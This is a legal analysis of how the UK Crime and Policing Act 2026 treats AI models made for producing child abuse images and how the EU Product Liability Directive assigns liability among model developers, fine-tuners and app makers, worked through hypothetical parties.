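It fills a gap in the law, because making or possessing child abuse images was already illegal, but having a model specially trained to produce them was not. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes offenders who train ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks such material, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

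Suppose A had published a general image model and B had retrained it on abuse images. B would commit the offence by making the file, even before producing any pictures. E would commit it by possessing the file, unless E could prove they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. C would not be guilty of storing a user's upload if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly once it knew. A would not commit the offence because it did not make its model for that use. The factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the statute contains no general exemption for them. They are protected because the word "for" limits the offence to models made or adapted for this purpose, so a developer who adapted a model for it would also be guilty.

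Banning possession works here because almost nobody has a lawful reason to hold such a model. The same approach would be harder to apply to fraud. A ban on models "made or adapted for fraud" would cover a model that somebody trained on scam scripts and sold to criminals, but probably not the model E used, which B adapted to answer honest questions about money.

The people with a lawful reason include those who test safeguards. The minister Lord Hanson explained in a November 2025 letter about the bill, *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, that existing law blocked companies from testing whether an AI could produce abuse images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed. The Act lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers through regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft, according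 to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). According to Hanson, the testing power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Testers cannot rely on the new defence until regulations authorise them.

The same statute, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, treats services differently. Under another of its offences, people who provide, maintain or moderate an internet service face up to ten years in prison, but only if they intend to facilitate child sexual abuse. *Online Safety*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that ministers can also extend existing online safety duties to "AI services", which include chatbots. An operator would have to keep meeting those duties, whereas a person who holds a banned file can comply only by getting rid of it.

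### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation, so it doesn't prescribe particular safeguards. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. "Product" now includes software, whether it is on the user's device or in the cloud, according to a recital reproduced by Lexaris.

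If D's app recommends a double dose and puts a user in hospital, D is liable as the app's manufacturer, even if the fault lies in the model that D gets through C, because a manufacturer is liable for the components it builds in. The user may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model with billions of weights. If proving a defect is excessively difficult for technical reasons and a defect seems likely, the court must presume one, though D can try to rebut that presumption.

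A and B might also be liable as makers of a defective component, but the Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply "outside the course of a commercial activity". The exclusion is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. It should cover a student who posts fine-tuned weights as a hobby. A company is in a weaker position, because under the Directive supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. If A gives its weights away to attract customers to a paid service, it probably can't rely on the exclusion. A licence that bans certain uses may also put the weights outside the exclusion, since the recital describes open-source licences as allowing anyone to run and change the software.

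It is less clear whether weights published on their own count as software. The recital excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but doesn't mention providers of models. Weights that come with the code to run them look much more like a program than a book. Weights inside D's app would probably count as a component even if they aren't software, because components can be intangible.

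The hardest question is who is liable for B's changes. A can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it published the model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer, which seems to describe B. But "control" includes authorising or consenting to a modification, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify. A court might decide that a general licence is not consent to each particular change, but the text can be read either way.

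The definition of a substantial modification causes another problem. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. A careful developer will foresee that people will remove its model's refusals, and several AI laws encourage developers to consider this. Read literally, the Directive would then leave responsibility with A because A foresaw the change, while a developer that never considered it could more easily pass responsibility to B.

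The pensioners probably could not recover the money they sent to E under the Directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Savings transferred to a fraudster do not fit any of these, so they would have to recover the money from E or rely on other law.
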